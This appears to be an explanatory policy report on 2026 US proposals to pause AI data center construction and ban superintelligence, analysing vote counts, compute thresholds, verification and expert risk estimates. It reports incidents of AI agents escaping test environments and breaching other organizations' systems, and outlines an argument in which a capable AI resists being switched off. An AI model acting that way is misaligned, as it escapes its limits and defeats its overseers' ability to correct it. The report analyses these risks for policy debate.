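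On 17 November, two weeks after the election, Food & Water Watch held a press conference outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass the Sanders bill. McGovern demanded a nationwide moratorium and said Trump and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Rep. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, pollution and strain on the grid. Two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium.

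### How many votes a moratorium needs

None of the committees that received the House and Senate bills had acted on them by the end of August. A committee normally holds hearings on a bill, amends it and votes on it before the full chamber votes. If a House committee refuses to act, a discharge petition can force the bill to the floor, but 218 members must sign it, as many as it takes to pass the bill when every member votes.

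The bill would then have to get through these votes, assuming every seat is filled and everyone votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Formal supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 15 at the end of August |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | Sanders alone in April |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | The same |

The House figure comes from LegiScan and counts Ocasio-Cortez and her 14 cosponsors, all Democrats. They would need 203 more votes to pass the bill.

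Cosponsor counts understate support. Pallone, Pingree, Omar, Jayapal and Frost had all spoken favorably of a moratorium by November, but none was on the August list of cosponsors. The Ratepayer Protection Act had only 42 cosponsors and won 417 votes. But that bill required little of anyone and leaders of both parties supported it, so the moratorium is unlikely to gain nearly as many votes beyond its cosponsors.

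The Senate is a bigger obstacle than the House. Several Democrats have indicated they wouldn't vote for the bill, and even if all of them did, Sanders would probably need Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley might be one, but he would have to accept conditions on AI safety, union labor and climate change that he hasn't asked for. Dropping them might win him over, but Sanders would lose most of what he wants from the moratorium.

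Congress can pass some budget bills with a simple majority in the Senate through a process called reconciliation. A construction ban probably wouldn't qualify, because the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A tax on data centers would have a better chance.

Trump would almost certainly veto a national moratorium, given his support for building as fast as possible. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. Unless Trump changes his mind or Republicans turn against data centers in large numbers, the bill has very little chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029.

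Congress might take a smaller step through the annual spending bills, which it has to pass in some form to keep the government open. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the budget for the Interior Department and the EPA. Her subcommittee could try to bar the EPA from spending money on its plan to let developers build before they have permits. The ban would also need the Senate's agreement and Trump's signature, but he would find it harder to veto a whole spending bill than a separate bill on data centers.

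### What changes in January 2027

Bills that haven't become law lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers and collect cosponsors again. Hamawy and Lawrence will be able to sign on once they take office. The sponsors could also define "at scale", set a penalty and fix the error in the export section in the new versions.

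The change in majority will give Democrats control of the committees. These senior members are in line to become chairs:

| Committee | In line to chair | Position on a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Supports one if Congress can't agree on rules |
| House Rules | Jim McGovern | Cosponsors the bill and wants a vote |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Preferred more renewable energy in December 2025 |
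| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Martin Heinrich | Has proposed making data centers pay for the grid |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Bernie Sanders | Wrote the Senate bill |

McGovern's position could matter a lot, because the Rules Committee sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor. But its majority usually works closely with the speaker, so McGovern would probably need Jeffries's consent to hold a vote. Pallone could hold hearings on the bill without that consent, though NOTUS reported before the election that he hadn't committed to pushing a moratorium as chair.

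In the Senate, the bill would probably go back to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell could take no action on it. Sanders's own committee doesn't have jurisdiction over data center construction. It covers labor, though, so he could use it to question AI executives about job losses and to work on the worker protections his bill would require.

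## August to December 2026: Sanders asks for a pause on advanced AI itself

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would let companies keep training more powerful models in the data centers they already have. On 10 August 2026, Sanders asked three of them to stop that training too. "Pause AI development. It is not too late to avoid disaster," he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

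Sanders had already raised the fear behind the letter in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, which described a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. But until August, his main remedy had been to limit data center construction.

In the letter, Sanders (2026) cited a loss of control over a model at OpenAI in July and news that AI had created new viruses "for the first time ever". It is doubtful that this was the first time, since researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford had reported in September 2025 using AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

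He also held the companies to their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar commitments. But each company decides for itself when its safeguards have fallen short, so it can keep its promise without ever pausing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor its commitment. That may be too harsh, because The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) reported that one of them had "already hit pause" in the week of the letter.

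Sanders didn't address the letter to Google or Elon Musk's AI company. If the three companies he did address had agreed to pause, two of their main American competitors could have kept developing advanced AI.

### How presidential hopefuls answered

Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 potential Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's request. Only one answered directly, and none endorsed it. About half didn't reply, including former vice president Kamala Harris, Gov. Gavin Newsom of California and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg.

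Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing the idea. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said. He wanted the time used to plan how to meet the country's energy needs, which addressed data centers rather than machines that humans can't control. Others also talked about data centers. A spokesperson for Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona said communities that don't want them shouldn't have them, and aides to Sens. Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill on energy costs. Data centers were the safer subject because voters already disliked them and a candidate could promise to make companies pay without opposing AI.

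By late September, two of the candidates had taken steps on AI that fell short of a pause. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Gov. Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan to regulate AI and that Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

### What the superintelligence bill would do

Within weeks, Sanders turned his request into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

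The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Ostrovsky estimates that a recent leading training run used ten times as much computation, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used about twice as much for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above the threshold. The threshold would therefore cover many more systems than the few most advanced ones, although Casar has stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

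A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. After that, a company could train an equally capable model while staying just below the threshold.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This makes it easier to end than the data center moratorium, which needs another act of Congress. The president could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving jobs vacant. Even a president who wanted to fill the jobs might struggle to, because the department would compete with AI companies for people who understand advanced models.

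After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Passing the bill would do much to meet the first of the eight conditions for lifting the data center moratorium, but little to meet the other seven.

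The scope of the permanent ban is harder to define. In their summary, Sanders and Casar extend it to systems that only match human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They don't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Today's leading models already match skilled people on many written tests and programming tasks, so on a loose reading the ban might cover a system that companies already sell. Stan describes the bill's text more narrowly, as covering systems that beat humans in most domains. The scope matters because the department could never approve a banned system, though it could later approve a paused one.

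The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what Sanders fears, but harder to test, since nobody can safely let a system try it. The bill also lists warning signs, such as a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify its own functions.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The data center bill has no stated penalty.

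Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler had already introduced a much milder alternative in the House. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

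### The speech of 2 December

Sanders brought the demand to the Senate floor on Wednesday, 2 December. "Yes, in my view AI is a national emergency," he said, and he asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His office published the prepared remarks. (Newsweek dated the speech to Tuesday, but Axios and Fortune both put it on Wednesday.)

The declaration had no legal effect. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and no vote followed the speech, as Gioino pointed out. Sanders's phrase "in my view" suggests that he was describing the danger rather than claiming the power to declare an emergency. The superintelligence bill had not moved since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026).

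Sanders spent much of the speech repeating his warnings about jobs, privacy, democracy and children, but his main worry was human survival. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as conceding that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and adding, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

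Sanders compared AI companies to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick, and said the authorities would step in in both cases. These comparisons leave out the most difficult part of his case. Inspectors usually close a restaurant after somebody falls ill, but if AI could wipe out humanity, regulators would have to act before the harm happened and without proof that it would. Drug approval is a better comparison, since a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

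Some of his evidence was weak. Sanders suggested that recent outages in banking, air travel and email might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". The Trump administration said the outages weren't major coordinated cyberattacks, and nobody has publicly established that AI caused them. He also called the 46 local votes against data centers "an unmistakable message", though most opponents seem to worry about water, land and electricity. A Politico poll that Giella cited is more relevant. About two thirds of Americans in it thought there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

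### The argument that AI could end humanity

Developers train an AI model and test what it does rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they still can't fully explain why it behaves as it does. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may treat a restriction as another obstacle. As long as people can notice this and switch the system off, they can learn from the mistake. But a system that was better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might prevent them from switching it off, and they might then have no way to correct the mistake.

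Good evidence supports the early steps in this argument. The last step is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so Sanders relies on the judgment of experts. He told the Senate that he was "not an expert."

Sanders's best-known number is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, quoted in the March data center bill, of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". Hinton has described the estimate as a gut feeling, and he didn't calculate it from data or a model. He has also said it would be higher if he ignored the views of colleagues who are less worried.

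Other experts' estimates vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median answer to the main question was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 percent. Compared with these results, Hinton's figure is high but not extreme, though both studies predate much of the recent progress in AI.

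Arguing over the exact probability may not settle much. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and most people who accepted that estimate would support an expensive precaution if it worked. It is more useful to ask how much a particular law would reduce the risk, which can't be determined from Hinton's estimate.

### What the two open letters asked for

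*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 letter, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". No leading laboratory stopped. Musk, who signed the letter, founded his own AI company that year.

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with "strong public buy-in". Sanders quotes the statement in his data center bill, but the ban in his later bill goes further because it is permanent. Congress could repeal that ban, though the bill sets no safety standard for researchers to work toward.

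A third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Fortune (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed it in July 2026, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Curi, Sanders planned to cite the signatories in December as part of a growing number of people warning about losing control. That description is fair, but the signatories hadn't asked for the pause he wanted. Their request implies that the tools for a controlled slowdown don't exist yet.

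### Why "if others did too" matters

The data center bill also quotes the heads of two leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill quotes both men fairly because it includes their conditions, but it doesn't meet those conditions.

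A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the dangerous system may still get built. Its leaders might therefore keep racing even if they would prefer everyone to slow down. In that case, each company mainly needs assurance that the others will stop. But if a company would secretly rather race while its rivals pause, someone also has to enforce the agreement.

A federal law could solve this problem among American companies, since it would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's company on the same day. This is a good argument for legislation over another letter. Such a law could also meet the part of Hassabis's condition that concerns American companies.

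Getting other countries to cooperate is much harder. The data center bill would halt American construction first and pressure foreign governments only by withholding computing hardware. The superintelligence bill would make international agreements a goal of US policy and direct the new department to work on them with the State Department, but its domestic pause would begin whether or not any other country agreed.

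Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international deal. He replied that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a reasonable answer to a company that wants to regulate itself, but it doesn't address what China would do during an American pause.

Sanders could argue that the United States can risk pausing first because it has far more computing power than China. A pause might also persuade Chinese leaders that an American offer was serious. But Congress would give up its best bargaining chip before negotiations began. A bill could address this by setting a short pause that continued only if China took matching steps, or by delaying the pause until both governments had agreed on inspections.

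Neither government seemed close to that in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, and Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) notes that technology executives were urging the UN to act at the same time.

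### What became more worrying in 2026

Two developments made the safety argument harder to dismiss than it had been at Stanford in February.

In the summer and fall, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments and gotten into other organizations' computer systems. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one breach. These incidents are strong evidence that leading developers can't yet reliably contain their current systems, but much weaker evidence that such a system could take over, since people did eventually find out and respond. Sanders says the companies are "losing control", which describes the individual incidents better than the technology as a whole.

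In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to the company's internal data and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

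METR's finding matters because many fears about superintelligence depend on AI improving its own successors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The finding doesn't show that this has begun, since people still direct the research and one company's progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to messier ones. But if progress has doubled in speed, regulators have half as long to respond to each new ability.

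### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with their view.

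They argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable before a new model makes much difference to patients. This is a strong reply to Sanders's prediction of a sudden wave of job losses. It is less reassuring about an agent that breaks into a computer system, because the agent can attack a victim that hasn't adopted AI.

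Kapoor and his coauthors recommend societal resilience against such dangers, which they call the most neglected defense. This could mean fixing software flaws faster, keeping backup systems for banks and power grids, and improving detection of new diseases. These measures would help whether an attack came from a rogue AI, a criminal or a foreign government, and the United States could start on them without waiting for China.

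The disagreement with Sanders is about whether society will get the chance to learn from AI failures. If AI causes a series of serious but limited accidents, resilience looks like the better choice, and a pause would delay useful medicine and research for little gain. Stopping first makes more sense if a single failure could be irreversible, because backups may not help. Congress could also do both by funding resilience during a pause.

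### Pausing construction or pausing training

A pause on data center construction is much easier to verify than a pause on advanced AI itself, because satellites can photograph a new site's power lines and cooling equipment. This would be useful in a treaty, since foreign governments could check compliance without sending inspectors, except for chip upgrades inside existing buildings.

A training run is harder to see. As a rough calculation, an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training:

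- 10^25 ÷ 400 trillion = 25 billion seconds on one chip, or about 290,000 days
- 290,000 ÷ 3,000 chips = about 97 days
- 290,000 ÷ 1.1 million chips = about a quarter of a day

A company could therefore reach the bill's threshold in about three months with 3,000 chips, which would need only 4 or 5 MW. A site with as much compute as Colossus 2 could reach it in about six hours. The building would look the same from outside as it did when its chips were used to answer customers' questions.

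Inspectors would need access to the companies' records. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. A developer would have to account for those snapshots, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Governments would also need to know who owns the chips, and rival countries would have to let each other's inspectors in. In the meantime, whistleblowers might be the best check, and the threat of prison would give employees a reason to refuse illegal work.

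But a training pause addresses the risk much more directly. If the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, the obvious step is to stop making them, which a construction pause wouldn't do.

| | Construction pause | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New and upgraded data centers | Training above a set amount of compute |
| What continues | Training in existing data centers | Building, and use of existing models |
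| How to check it | Satellites, permits, power connections | Company records, chip inspections, whistleblowers |
| Main loophole | Better software | Efficient models just below the threshold |
| Effect on local power and water | Direct | Small |

A training pause has another weakness if construction continues. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, companies would have nearly seven times as much compute after two years, and the first models trained after the pause could be a bigger jump than any before. A construction pause would reduce that jump and, unlike a training pause, limit how many copies of an AI agent companies could run.

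Sanders's September bill is better targeted at safety than his March bill, but harder to enforce. Passing both would cover some of the gaps in each, at a much higher economic cost. Neither bill would stop a foreign developer that already had enough chips.
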